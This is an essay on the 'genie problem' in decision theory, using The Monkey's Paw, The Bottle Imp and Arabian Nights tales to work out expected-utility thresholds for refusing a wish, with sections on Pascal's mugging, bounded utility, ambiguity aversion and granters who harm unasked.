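# The Genie Problem: When Refusing a Wish Is the Best Choice

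## The offer of a wish and the option of refusing it

The genie problem is a question in decision theory, the study of how someone with given aims should choose when the results are uncertain. A powerful agent offers a person a wish. The person does not know the agent's motives and may either name a wish or decline. Before choosing what to wish for, the person must decide whether to wish at all. The genie problem concerns this decision and what the person would have to believe about the agent for declining to be the best choice.

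### The monkey's paw

W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) centers on such an offer. Sergeant-Major Morris visits Mr. and Mrs. White and their grown son Herbert and shows them a dried monkey's paw from India. A fakir, or holy man, put a spell on it so that three men could each have three wishes. He wanted to show that fate governs people's lives and that anyone who interferes with it does so "to their sorrow". Morris has had his three wishes and does not care to discuss them. He does not know what the first owner's first two wishes were, but the third was for death.

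Morris throws the paw on the fire. White snatches it out, and Morris urges him to throw it back, but adds that if he must wish, he should wish for something sensible. White cannot think of anything, because it seems to him that he has all he wants. Herbert suggests two hundred pounds, enough to clear the debt on the house, and White wishes for that. The next day a man from Maw and Meggins, Herbert's employer, comes to the house and tells the parents that Herbert has died in the machinery. The firm admits no liability but offers them two hundred pounds in compensation.

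About a week after the burial, Mrs. White remembers that two wishes remain and makes her husband wish their son alive again. He does it against his will, since Herbert has been dead ten days and the accident disfigured him so badly that his father could recognise him only by his clothes. Later that night there is a knock at the door. While his wife struggles with the bolt, White finds the paw on the floor and makes his last wish, which Jacobs never states. The knocking stops, and the road outside is empty.

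White is the *wisher*, the person who is offered a wish and may make it or refuse. The paw is the *granter*, meaning any agent or device that carries out a wish. The *default* is what happens if the wisher asks for nothing, and like any other outcome, it has a value for the wisher. The Whites' default was a debt on the house and a living son. The paw posed no evident danger to the family while nobody used it. It sat in the parlour for more than a week between the first wish and the second, and nothing further happened to them.

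The default is the course of events that would follow if no wish were made, rather than a snapshot of life just before the offer. In "The Monkey's Paw," White recalls Morris's remark that the wishes came true so naturally that one could put them down to coincidence. If the machinery would have killed Herbert anyway, then the default already included his death and the wish did no harm. The relevant comparison is between the default and the events that follow a wish, and nobody in the story observes both.

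Finally, a *wish* is best understood as a request that permits a set of outcomes, from which the granter picks one. When White wishes for two hundred pounds, Herbert jokes that the money might drop on his father's head from the sky, and says he expects it to turn up in a big bag in the middle of the bed. A payment for a death fits the words just as well. White chose the set of outcomes when he spoke, and had no further say. His wish for his son to be alive again likewise permits both Herbert in good health and Herbert as the machinery left him, and White scrabbles across the floor for the paw because he fears the second.

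In a doctoral thesis on decision theory, Mullen (2018) proposed that a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make. On that account, White could decide to say the words or to keep quiet, but he never had the option of receiving two hundred pounds without harm.

White's third wish undoes the second but leaves him short of the default, because Herbert stays dead. In the folk tales behind the story, the last wish usually comes closer to restoring it. In Charles Perrault's version, as summarized on the University of Colorado's *Souhaits ridicules* page, Jupiter grants a man three wishes. The man idly asks for a sausage, wishes it onto the end of his wife's nose when she scolds him, and gives up the chance of a crown to get it off again. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of ‘The Three Wishes’* (2018) describes a ninth-century Persian version in which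 a husband asks for a larger penis, finds it too heavy to carry, loses it altogether with the second wish, and needs the third to recover what he started with. According to The Story Museum, many countries have their own version, usually with much the same ending. A wisher who uses the last wish to get back to the start has done, at best, as well as someone who refused at the outset.

### Utility and expected utility

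Whether White should have wished depends on how good or bad each possible result would be for him and how likely he thought each one was. Decision theorists express how good an outcome is for a person as a number, its *utility*. The person prefers outcomes with higher utilities, and the gaps between utilities reflect which risks the person would take for which gains. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so we can set the default at 0.

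Suppose White values receiving two hundred pounds harmlessly at +10, and receiving the same money together with Herbert's death at −990. The loss is 99 times as large as the gain, so White would be indifferent between leaving the paw alone and taking a gamble with a 99% chance of harmless money and a 1% chance of losing his son. A real father would probably demand far better odds, but these figures keep the arithmetic simple.

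The *expected utility* of a choice is an average over its possible outcomes. One multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If White is 95 per cent confident that the money will come harmlessly, the expected utility of his wish is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−990) = 9.5 − 49.5 = −40.

Refusing is worth 0, so he should refuse, even though he thinks the wish will very probably turn out well. At 99.5 per cent confidence, the expected value of wishing becomes 9.95 − 4.95 = +5, and he should wish. The *threshold probability* lies between those two confidence levels. It is the chance of a friendly granter above which wishing has a higher expected value than refusing.

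In this calculation, refusing is judged by its value, like any other option. Refusing was the better choice for White because his default was comfortable. If his family had faced a ruin that he valued at −60, the same wish at the same 95 per cent confidence, still worth −40, would have been better than refusing. Suspicion of the granter is never enough by itself to decide the question, since a desperate person may reasonably accept an offer that a contented one should refuse.

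### Four kinds of granter

The 95 per cent in the example has to come from somewhere, and it comes from what the wisher believes about the granter. Four kinds are worth separating:

- A *friendly* granter picks the permitted outcome that the wisher would like best.
- An *indifferent* granter satisfies the words and gives no weight to anything else the wisher values.
- A *self-interested* granter must comply with the words but has aims of its own that conflict with the wisher's.
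- A *hostile* granter has ill will, and picks the permitted outcome that is worst for the wisher.

White's request for two hundred pounds would turn out differently with each kind of granter. A friendly granter would find him the money at nobody's expense. An indifferent one might use the nearest source, even if that were a firm's compensation for Herbert's death, because it would give Herbert's life no weight. A self-interested granter would act according to its own aims. If it wanted to pass quickly to a new owner, for example, it might choose whatever outcome made White most anxious to be rid of it. A hostile granter would have done worse than the paw did, since White's wording also allowed an outcome in which he lost both his son and his wife.

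The paw is hard to classify by this strict standard. The fakir meant the wishes to bring sorrow, which looks like ill will, or at least like a lesson that harms the wisher. Yet someone who knew only about the payment and the accident could not rule out indifference. White also had the first owner's last wish as evidence about the granter.

With these kinds in hand, the genie problem has an exact form. Write u for the wisher's utility and d for the default. Let p(k) be the probability, in the wisher's opinion, that the granter is of kind k, and let g(k, w) be the outcome that a granter of kind k would pick from those that the wish w permits. Refusing is better than every available wish when, for every w,

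Σₖ p(k) × u(g(k, w)) < u(d).

The left side is the expected utility of making the wish w, summed over the kinds of granter as the earlier example was summed over two outcomes. The genie problem is to identify which beliefs about the granter make the inequality true for all the wishes on offer.

A case for refusing has to cover all the wishes the person could make. Showing that two hundred pounds was a foolish thing to ask for shows only that one wish falls short of the default. A more careful request might permit fewer outcomes, or none that are very bad. The wisher also needs to know more about the granter than its label. A friendly granter will pick the permitted outcome that is best for the wisher, and a hostile one will pick the worst, but an indifferent or self-interested granter could pick almost any of them, depending on what is easiest or what its own aims require.

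The right side of the formula also rests on an assumption, that the default has the same value whatever the granter is like. The formula therefore fits a granter that leaves people alone when they ask for nothing. A granter that punished refusals would require a different comparison.

### Two other reasons for refusing

If the wisher were certain that the granter was friendly, and some wish permitted an outcome better than the default, the genie problem's case for refusing would no longer hold. Other reasons for turning down a wish would still apply, and they are easy to confuse with distrust of the granter.

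Someone offered a wish may know in advance what harm it could bring. In Robert Louis Stevenson's *The Bottle Imp* (1891), an imp in a bottle gives the bottle's owner anything he desires except a longer life. An owner who dies before selling the bottle burns in hell forever. He can sell it only for coins and only for less than he paid, and if he breaks these rules or abandons the bottle, it comes back to him. A rich and unhappy man in San Francisco explains most of this to Keawe, a Hawaiian sailor, who buys the bottle for about fifty dollars.

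A careful buyer would start from the last possible sale. The lowest price in American money is one cent, and whoever pays it can never sell for less, so nobody who minds going to hell should pay it. An owner who paid two cents will then find no buyer, so nobody should pay two cents either. The same reasoning extends through all 4,999 prices below fifty dollars to Keawe's purchase. Game theorists call this method *backward induction*.

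In *Robert Louis Stevenson's Bottle Imp*, Kukushkin (2015) treated the story as a model of a financial pyramid. Anyone who refuses to take part neither gains nor loses, while anyone who accepts gains if they can find a replacement on the same conditions and loses if they cannot. Because the number of possible replacements is finite, rational agents refuse at every step. This result changes if private information is suitably uneven and there is an arbitrarily small probability of a bailout, which would give the last participant the same gain as everyone else. People then accept in equilibrium when enough steps remain, meaning that each of them is choosing well given what the others do, at every stage the game could reach.

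Stevenson's characters get around the argument in other ways. Keawe knowingly buys the bottle back for one cent because he has leprosy and cannot otherwise marry Kokua, the woman he loves. She then points out that a French centime is worth about a fifth of a cent, which allows a few more sales, though one must still be the last. The story ends happily only because a drunken boatswain buys the bottle for two centimes and, despite hearing about hell, refuses to part with it because he reckons he is "going anyway".

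Damnation comes with owning the bottle, so Keawe would have the same reason not to buy it even if he could trust the imp to give him exactly what he wanted. Stevenson did include a small genie problem in the story, though. Keawe wishes for a fine house on the Kona coast and comes home to learn that his uncle has died and his cousin has drowned. He inherits the land for the house and exactly the sum the architect asks for building it. He resolves to make no more wishes while he has the bottle. Unlike the case against buying, this decision is a response to how the imp interpreted his wish.

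The other reason for refusing is doubt about whether getting what one wants makes a life better. In Charlie Huenemann's dialogue *Conversation with a Genie* (2019), a traveller turns the wishes down because of this doubt. Trusting the granter completely does not remove it, because a friendly granter picks what the wisher would like best, and the wisher's likings may be a poor guide to a good life. This is a doubt about whether the utilities measure anything worth having, whereas the genie problem takes the utilities as given and treats the granter's pick as uncertain.

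White comes close to a reason of this sort when he says he already has all he wants, though he thinks his wants are satisfied rather than doubting them. Had he stopped there, he would have refused without an opinion about the paw. Once Herbert named something White did want, only a judgement about the paw could have kept him from asking for it.

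## When refusing has the higher expected value

How much a wisher must doubt the granter to justify refusing depends on what the wisher could gain and lose. The calculation is easiest when the granter can only be friendly or hostile.

### The argument and its threshold

1. The granter is friendly with probability p and hostile with probability 1 − p.
2. If the granter is friendly, the wish leads to an outcome worth g, which is more than the default is worth.
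3. If the granter is hostile, the wish leads to an outcome worth b, which is less than the default is worth.
4. If the wisher asks for nothing, the default follows, and it is worth d whichever kind of granter made the offer.
5. The wisher should choose the option with the highest expected utility.
6. For every wish on offer, p is so low that the wish's expected utility falls short of d.
7. So the wisher should refuse.

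Premise 4 assumes that a hostile granter acts against the wisher only if asked for a wish. Premise 1 leaves out indifferent and self-interested granters, but the wisher can include them by letting b be the average value of what all the unfriendly kinds would do, weighted by how likely each kind is.

To check premise 6, the wisher needs to know how low p has to be. The expected utility of a wish is pg + (1 − p)b, so wishing beats refusing when

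pg + (1 − p)b > d.

The left side equals b + p(g − b). Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by g − b, which is positive, gives

p > (d − b)/(g − b).

The right side is the threshold probability. Its numerator is the loss the wisher suffers if the granter is hostile, and its denominator is the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one. Equivalently, the odds of a friendly granter, p to 1 − p, must be better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

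As an illustration, suppose the default is worth 0 to a wisher who is thinking of asking for a fortune. A friendly granter would provide one worth 100. A hostile granter would provide it in a way that ruins the wisher's life, with a value of −900. The threshold is 900/1,000, or 0.9. If the wisher puts the chance of a friendly granter at 0.8, the wish is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−900) = 80 − 180 = −100,

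and refusing wins. At p = 0.95 the same wish would be worth 95 − 45 = +50.

Since the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, the wisher could have written the same preferences as d = 50, g = 60 and b = −40, and the threshold would still be 0.9. The threshold does depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between the values, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. The walker should leave it only if the chance of dry weather is above 1/2, and it is 0.4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the three values are instead 4, 8 and 2, the walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but the threshold falls to 2/6 and the walker should leave the umbrella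 at home. A wisher likewise has to judge how much worse the harm would be than the default, not only whether it would be worse.

### Small wishes and large ones

Premise 6 covers every wish on offer, but the calculation so far has ruled out only the fortune. Suppose the same wisher, still at p = 0.8, considers asking for a good dinner instead. The dinner is worth 10 from a friendly granter. If the worst a hostile granter can do with the wish is cause a night of food poisoning, worth −20, the threshold is 20/30, or 2/3. Asking for the dinner then has an expected value of 8 − 4 = +4, so the wisher should ask for it.

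This result depends entirely on the −20. A request for a good dinner also permits a delicious one containing a slow poison, which a hostile granter would prefer. If the granter can do the full −900 of harm through any wish, the expected value of wishing for dinner is 8 − 180 = −172. Refusing is again the better choice, and the modest wish is now worse than the greedy one because it carries the same danger for a tenth of the benefit.

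Asking for less therefore protects the wisher only if the possible harm shrinks faster than the possible benefit. At p = 0.8, the odds that the granter is friendly are 4 to 1, so wishing is better than refusing when the possible loss is less than four times the possible gain. If the harm shrank only in proportion to the benefit, from 900 to 90, the threshold for the dinner would be 0.9, the same as for the fortune.

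| Wish | Friendly granter | Hostile granter | Threshold | Value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 100 | −900 | 0.90 | −100 |
| Dinner, little harm possible | 10 | −20 | 0.67 | +4 |
| Dinner, harm in proportion | 10 | −90 | 0.90 | −10 |
| Dinner, full harm possible | 10 | −900 | 0.99 | −172 |
| Larger fortune, same full harm | 300 | −900 | 0.75 | +60 |

The last row is a problem for the argument. If a hostile granter can do at most 900 of harm, whatever the wish, a wisher at p = 0.8 should accept any offer worth more than 225. Someone who refuses the fortune as too dangerous should therefore ask for a larger one. Refusing is better than every wish only if no offer is worth more than 225, or if the harm a hostile granter can do grows with the value of the wish.

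### A tiny chance of an enormous prize

If the possible loss stays fixed, the threshold for accepting falls towards zero as the prize grows. A wisher who is almost certain that the granter is lying would still do best to accept if the promised prize were big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave the problem its name. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary digits.

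*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a version that is closer to a wish. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal values every happy day equally, with no upper limit, and thinks the contents of his wallet are worth one such day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days in exchange for a wallet worth one, so he hands it over. In the terms used above, d is 0, b is −1 and g is just under 10¹⁸. The threshold is 10⁻¹⁸, and Pascal's p is a hundred times higher.

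The offer looks low-risk because Pascal can lose only his wallet. A wisher dealing with a genie has more to fear, since an agent that can grant 1,000 quadrillion happy days could presumably inflict as many miserable ones. However large the prize is, the threshold is 1/2 if the possible harm always equals the possible gain, and 0.9 if the harm is always nine times the gain. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly an ordinary thief, but a thief would take only his wallet. Pascal should therefore keep his money unless he has reason to think a friendly magician is more likely than a hostile one.

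Readers made a similar point under Yudkowsky's post, noting that the stranger might kill all those people even after getting the five dollars. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky had already considered this problem, and he worried about an artificial intelligence that calculated such probabilities strictly instead of laughing the offer off. He argued that unless the possibilities cancelled exactly, the slightest difference between two tiny probabilities would outweigh everything else in its calculations. He did not claim to have a satisfactory solution.

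In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that another stranger might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused the mugger. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two prospects cancel out and he can decide on ordinary grounds.

On Hiller and Hasan's account, a person can ignore a remote possibility only if the alternative carries an equally likely and equally valuable one that they had overlooked. Some small risks therefore still count. Driving for no good reason, for example, is a little more likely to make the climate worse than better. A wisher who reasons this way also has to relax premise 4 slightly, because refusing would have remote consequences of its own, and the wisher would have to expect the good and bad ones to balance those of wishing.

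#### Limits on utility

Another reply is that nothing can be worth as much as the mugger promises. If no outcome could be worth more to Pascal than a million wallets, he would need at least about a one-in-a-million chance of being paid before handing over his wallet. At 1 in 10 quadrillion, no promise could persuade him. Decision theory supports such a limit on value. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Menger saw the need for one in 1934, and Arrow proved in 1970 that any utility function meeting the conditions of his expected utility theorem must have both an upper and a lower bound.

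*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) gives a related result for agents that consider every hypothesis a computer program could describe. If such an agent's utilities are computable and have no limit, there is always a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. The agent could not compare wishing with refusing, because neither option would have an expected utility.

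The limit has to apply to harms as well as prizes. Otherwise, a wisher who is 99.9999 per cent sure that a granter is friendly will still refuse if they can imagine a bad enough outcome in the remaining 0.0001 per cent. If nothing can be worse than −900, the threshold for a prize of 100 can never exceed 0.9, and a wisher who is surer than that should accept.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) illustrates a drawback of putting an upper limit on utility. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the ticket's probability of working by 0.999. Each swap seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and soon dies. Someone whose utility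 has an upper limit will refuse a swap at some point, but will then be turning down a ticket for ten times as many years to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

Beckstead and Thomas call that choice timid and taking all the swaps reckless. They show that the only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. An upper limit is easier to defend when the good is extra years of one person's life, which might become boring, than when it is lives saved, since saving a thousand times as many does seem far better. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) likewise objects that making every expected value finite forces people to change their values "even in finite cases".

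#### Other ways to resist the mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) tried a gentler remedy, in which Pascal allows for errors in his own estimates. In the simplest version, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Each mugger promises a prize large enough that the offer would be worth 1.5 wallets if Pascal's guess were right. When Pascal guesses the higher figure, he is too optimistic on average, and the offer is worth only about 0.75 of a wallet. When he guesses the lower figure, the prize is ten thousand times larger, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and accept offers from those who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes how large a prize must be for Pascal to accept, but he should still accept if the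 prize is large enough.

One can also give up expected utility for extreme cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), traces the idea of treating very small probabilities as zero to Nicolaus Bernoulli. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) relies instead on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level.

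Tarsney showed that people who are already very unsure how much value the world will contain can often use dominance to justify ordinary gambles with a higher expected value. Dominance does not require them to take gambles that depend on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. His result applies better to someone who cares about the total value in the world than to someone who wants a house.

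For the genie problem, the possibility of matching harm is the most useful of these replies. It doesn't require changing the wisher's utilities or the rule of expected utility, and it fits what one would expect of a very powerful agent. It doesn't help a wisher who has good reason to think that the granter's power to harm is limited while its power to reward is not. That wisher must either appeal to limited utilities or accept the wish.

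### A wisher without a probability

All of this assumes that the wisher can put a number on p, but someone who has just met their first genie might reasonably say they have no idea. *Decision Theory* distinguishes uncertainty, where a person can judge the probabilities, from ignorance, where they cannot, and from ambiguity, where they can do so for only some of the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Adam Elga that is close to the wisher's position. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see what evidence could fix the probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

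The *maximin* rule, meant for complete ignorance, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of asking for the fortune is −900 and that of refusing is 0, so the wisher refuses. They would also refuse the dinner, with its risk of food poisoning, and every other wish that a hostile granter could turn to harm. The *maximax* rule is to choose the option whose best outcome is highest, so the wisher would make all of these wishes. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that averages the best and worst outcomes, with a weight α on the best that reflects the person's optimism. For the fortune this average is (1 − α) × (−900) + α × 100, which is above zero only if α is above 0.9. This is the same threshold as before, but α measures the wisher's temperament rather than their beliefs.

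A wisher usually has at least a rough range for p in mind, and the argument for refusing still works with a range. If p lies between 0.5 and 0.85, the fortune is worth at most 85 − 135 = −50, so refusing is better throughout the range. A range leaves the choice unsettled only when the threshold falls inside it. If p could be anything from 0.7 to 0.95, the fortune is worth between −200 and +50. Under a rule that Isaac Levi defended, the wisher may then choose either option, because each has the higher expected utility at some probability within the range. Under a more cautious rule, which compares options by their lowest expected utility, the wisher refuses.

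Many people are cautious in just this way. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black for a $100 prize. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both preferences, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. Both preferred bets have known odds. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*, and a wisher who has it will be wary of a granter whose motives are unclear. Ellsberg also discussed a rule that mixes a person's best estimate with the worst case in the range. Suppose the wisher's best estimate is 0.92, at which the fortune is worth +20, but the range goes down to 0.7. Under this rule, the wisher should accept only if they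 give their best estimate a weight of more than 10/11.

Critics usually complain that such rules are too timid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that choosing by the lowest expected utility "appears too pessimistic", and that some philosophers see no good practical reason for ambiguity aversion. The complaint is stronger against maximin, under which someone would refuse a fortune from a granter they had trusted for years if there was any chance of a stomach ache. *Expected utility* (2002) describes maximin as an extreme case of theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes. John Rawls based his theory of justice on maximin, while John Harsanyi assumed expected utility and arrived at utilitarianism.

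Milder rules in the same family raise the threshold for accepting without making refusal automatic. In Lara Buchak's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r(p) of its probability. Such a wisher should accept when r(p) is greater than (d − b)/(g − b). If r(p) is p², which describes someone fairly averse to risk, the threshold for the fortune rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. At p = 0.8, the value of the dinner with limited harm drops from +4 to −0.8, so this wisher would refuse it too.

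An argument for refusing is weak if it depends on maximin, because maximin would rule out nearly every offer anyone could make. The argument is much stronger when every value of p in the wisher's range is below the threshold, because then both cautious and bold wishers can agree to refuse.

### When the default is bad

A bad default favours wishing, as it would have for White if his family had faced ruin. In the illustration, lowering the default's value by 10 points lowers the threshold by one percentage point. At d = −100 the threshold is 0.8, so for a wisher at p = 0.8, wishing and refusing have the same expected value. At d = −500 the threshold is 0.4, so the wisher should accept even if the granter is somewhat more likely to be hostile than friendly. At d = −900 wishing can't leave the wisher worse off than refusing, so any chance of a friendly granter is worth taking.

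Patients sometimes face real choices of this kind. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a patient who will die within weeks if nothing is done. Surgery might bring a long and happy life or death on the operating table. The paper points out that giving the long life infinite utility would explain why a patient might choose surgery however poor the odds. Finite utilities can also justify surgery at poor odds. Suppose death on the table is worth 0, the remaining weeks 2 and the long life 100. Surgery then has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 2 per cent. Under maximin, the patient would refuse even an operation with a 99 per cent chance of success, because dying within weeks is better than dying on the table.

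A desperate wisher can still set d too low by forgetting what they would do about the problem without the wish. A family in debt might sell the furniture, take in a lodger or bargain with the lender. If they compare the wish only with their present situation, they will accept offers they ought to refuse.

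## A granter who harms only if asked

The fourth premise of the argument for refusing assumes that a hostile granter is *hostile only if asked*, meaning that it harms the wisher after a wish and otherwise leaves the default alone. If a hostile granter would attack anyway, refusing doesn't keep a person safe, and the value of refusing has to include the harm the granter would still do.

### What the granter does in each case

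A granter can help or harm someone who asks, and it can harm or leave alone someone who doesn't. If the wisher knows what the granter would do, the best choices are these:

| | Not asked: leaves the default alone | Not asked: harms the wisher |
|---|---|---|
| Asked: helps | Ask | Ask |
| Asked: harms | Refuse | Take the smaller harm |

A plain benefactor belongs in the top left cell. The top right cell fits a protection racket, or a proud spirit that takes a refusal as an insult, so the wisher has two reasons to ask. In the bottom right cell the wisher is harmed either way, and if the two harms are equal, the choice makes no difference. Refusing is clearly best only in the bottom left cell, where the granter is hostile only if asked.

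Real wishers seldom know which case they are in. *Would you ask a genie to give you the solution to alignment?* (sudo, 2022) put such a case to readers of the forum LessWrong. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. A reader called JBlack answered that asking would make no meaningful difference, since an unaligned magical genie was already on the loose. JBlack would still probably ask for nothing, and hope that the genie went away instead of acting on some half-awake request. The two remarks are compatible, because silence gains nothing if the genie is certain to attack but becomes more valuable the more likely it is that the genie might leave when nobody speaks to it.

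### The chance of an unasked attack

In the earlier illustration, a wisher at p = 0.8 stood to gain 100 or lose 900, which made wishing for the fortune worth −100. Now let r be the probability that a hostile granter attacks a wisher who asks for nothing, and suppose that the attack is as bad as the corrupted wish. Refusing is then worth

0.2 × r × (−900) = −180r.

This is better than −100 only when r is below 5/9 (about 0.56). Above that, the wisher should ask for the fortune, even though the granter is no more trustworthy than before and the wish still has a negative expected value.

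The wish can do this well because it now adds less harm. With a hostile granter that attacks unasked five times in nine, the wisher would lose 500 on average even without wishing, so the wish adds only 400 to the expected loss. A one-in-five chance of losing an extra 400 exactly offsets a four-in-five chance of gaining 100. In the threshold formula, the loss of 900 shrinks to 900(1 − r), where r is the chance that a hostile granter attacks unasked, so wishing is justified at a lower probability that the granter is friendly.

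| Chance of an unasked attack (r) | Value of refusing at p = 0.8 | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | −45 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | −90 | 0.82 |
| 5/9 | −100 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −135 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −180 | 0 |

The trust needed to justify a wish falls as the wisher thinks a hostile granter more likely to attack unasked, but it falls slowly at first. If the wisher puts that chance at one in four, the trust needed is almost as high as if the chance were zero. The argument for refusing can therefore hold even if the wisher has some doubt about its fourth premise, that the granter harms only if asked.

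This reasoning depends on the wish replacing the attack. Someone already ruined by a wish may have little left to lose, so counting the 900 twice would be a mistake. But if the granter would corrupt the wish and then attack as well, with the same probability r and the same additional damage, the risk of attack lowers the value of both options by 180r. Wishing is then worth −100 − 180r and refusing −180r, so refusing is better by 100 whatever r is. The risk of an unprompted attack is a reason to wish only if wishing makes the attack less likely or less damaging.

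A friendly granter may also act without being asked. If it would give a silent wisher the fortune with probability s, refusing is worth 80s − 180r. At s = 0.5, refusing is better as long as r is below 7/9. People who expect a benefactor to notice what they need have less reason to ask for it and risk that the benefactor is an enemy.

A low value of r needs some explanation, because an agent with ill will and great power has no obvious reason to wait for an invitation. Its power might come from the wish. The monkey's paw, for example, seems to do nothing between wishes. A rule or a stronger agent might also hold the granter back until a person speaks, or the granter might have no interest in people who don't attract its attention. Any of these would support the fourth premise. If none of them applies, the wisher has little reason to think that staying silent is safe.

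### Asking for protection

A wisher who fears that the granter will attack unasked could wish for protection instead of a fortune. JBlack suggested that a wish to solve anything should probably be a wish to solve the alignment of genies. A more modest wisher could ask the granter to leave the family alone forever.

Suppose the wording of a wish binds the granter, but nothing binds it before someone makes a wish. If the family wished for protection, a friendly granter would leave them with the default, worth 0. A hostile one would look for a loophole, such as driving away the family's friends while keeping its distance from the family. If that outcome is worth −90, the wish for protection has an expected value of 0.2 × (−90) = −18. Refusing is worth −180r, so asking for protection is better when r exceeds 0.1.

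At r = 0.3, for instance, the fortune is worth −100, refusing −54 and protection −18. Refusing is better than wishing for the fortune but worse than wishing for protection. This is awkward for the argument, which depends on refusing being better than every available wish. The figure of 5/9 applies when the fortune is the only wish available. If the wisher can also ask for protection, refusing is best only when an unasked attack is much less likely than that. If the wording of the wish ruled out every harmful outcome, any chance of an unasked attack would be enough to justify asking.

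This depends on how far a wish's wording can constrain the granter. If a hostile granter can still do the full 900 of harm while granting the protective wish, asking for protection exposes the wisher to that harm. The wish is then worth −180, which is never better than refusing.

### The fisherman and the jinni

"The Fisherman and the Jinni", a tale from the *Arabian Nights*, shows how a person can miss the chance to refuse while refusing would still help. A poor fisherman pulls up a metal jar with a lead seal bearing the mark of Solomon. He pries it open, and a jinni comes out as smoke, takes shape and tells him to prepare for death. Solomon had shut the jinni in the jar for rebelling. At first the jinni vowed to make his rescuer rich, and later to grant three wishes. After centuries without rescue, he angrily swore to kill whoever freed him and let that person choose only how to die.

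By the time the fisherman hears this offer, he is in the bottom right cell of the table. The jinni will kill him whether or not he chooses a death. Choosing is slightly better, since he can ask for a quick death. If the vow bound the jinni to any death the fisherman named, he could have named old age, and the wish would have protected him from a granter that meant to attack anyway.

The fisherman put himself in danger by opening the jar. The jinni was harmless while the seal held, and the fisherman broke it before he knew that anyone was inside. A wisher who wants to check whether a granter is hostile only if asked should therefore also consider what happens before the wish. Rubbing a lamp or summoning a spirit may already give the granter the power to attack, and declining the wish would then be too late. Opening the jar some centuries earlier would have made the fisherman rich, but he could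 not tell from the jar how long the jinni had been waiting.

The fisherman saves himself by restoring the default, in which the jinni is sealed in the jar. He claims not to believe that so large a creature could fit into so small a jar, and when the jinni goes back in to prove it, the fisherman replaces the seal. He can now choose whether to let the jinni out, knowing the danger he missed the first time. He eventually does, but only after the jinni swears not to harm him. The jinni keeps the oath and leads him to a lake whose fish bring him to the notice of a king and make his fortune. The oath is effectively a wish for protection. The fisherman can demand it because he holds the jar, but he still has to trust the jinni to keep his word.

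### The empty wish

Someone who has to say something to a granter might try to ask for nothing. In a 2012 online discussion of malicious genies, a reader proposed "I wish for this wish to have no further effect beyond this utterance." If this wording worked as intended, it would permit only the default outcome. A hostile granter could then pick nothing worse, so the wish would be exactly as good as refusing.

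Another reader could not immediately see how a malicious genie could abuse this wish, but pointed out that it relies on unstated assumptions. "No effect" means no difference from some other course of events, so the granter has to accept the wisher's idea of what would have happened otherwise. The granter might compare the world with one in which the wisher said nothing, one in which the two never met, or the world as it was a moment before the wish. A hostile granter using the last comparison could satisfy the wording by stopping all change. The granter also has to share the wisher's view of what counts as an effect of a wish.

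The same reader also concluded that a granter amiable or constrained enough to read the empty wish as intended would probably grant some other wish without side effects, such as one for a resource the wisher could trade. If so, the empty wish is safe only with a granter from whom one could safely ask for more, which is a good reason not to treat it as a clever escape from a hostile granter. The argument isn't conclusive, because a wish for even a small benefit has to describe that benefit, and the description may contain a loophole that the empty wish lacks.

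The empty wish limits only the effects of the wish, so the granter can still do anything it would have done unasked. In the illustration, the empty wish is worth at most −180r, the same as refusing, so it doesn't protect a wisher who fears an unasked attack. That wisher would need a wish about the granter's behaviour.

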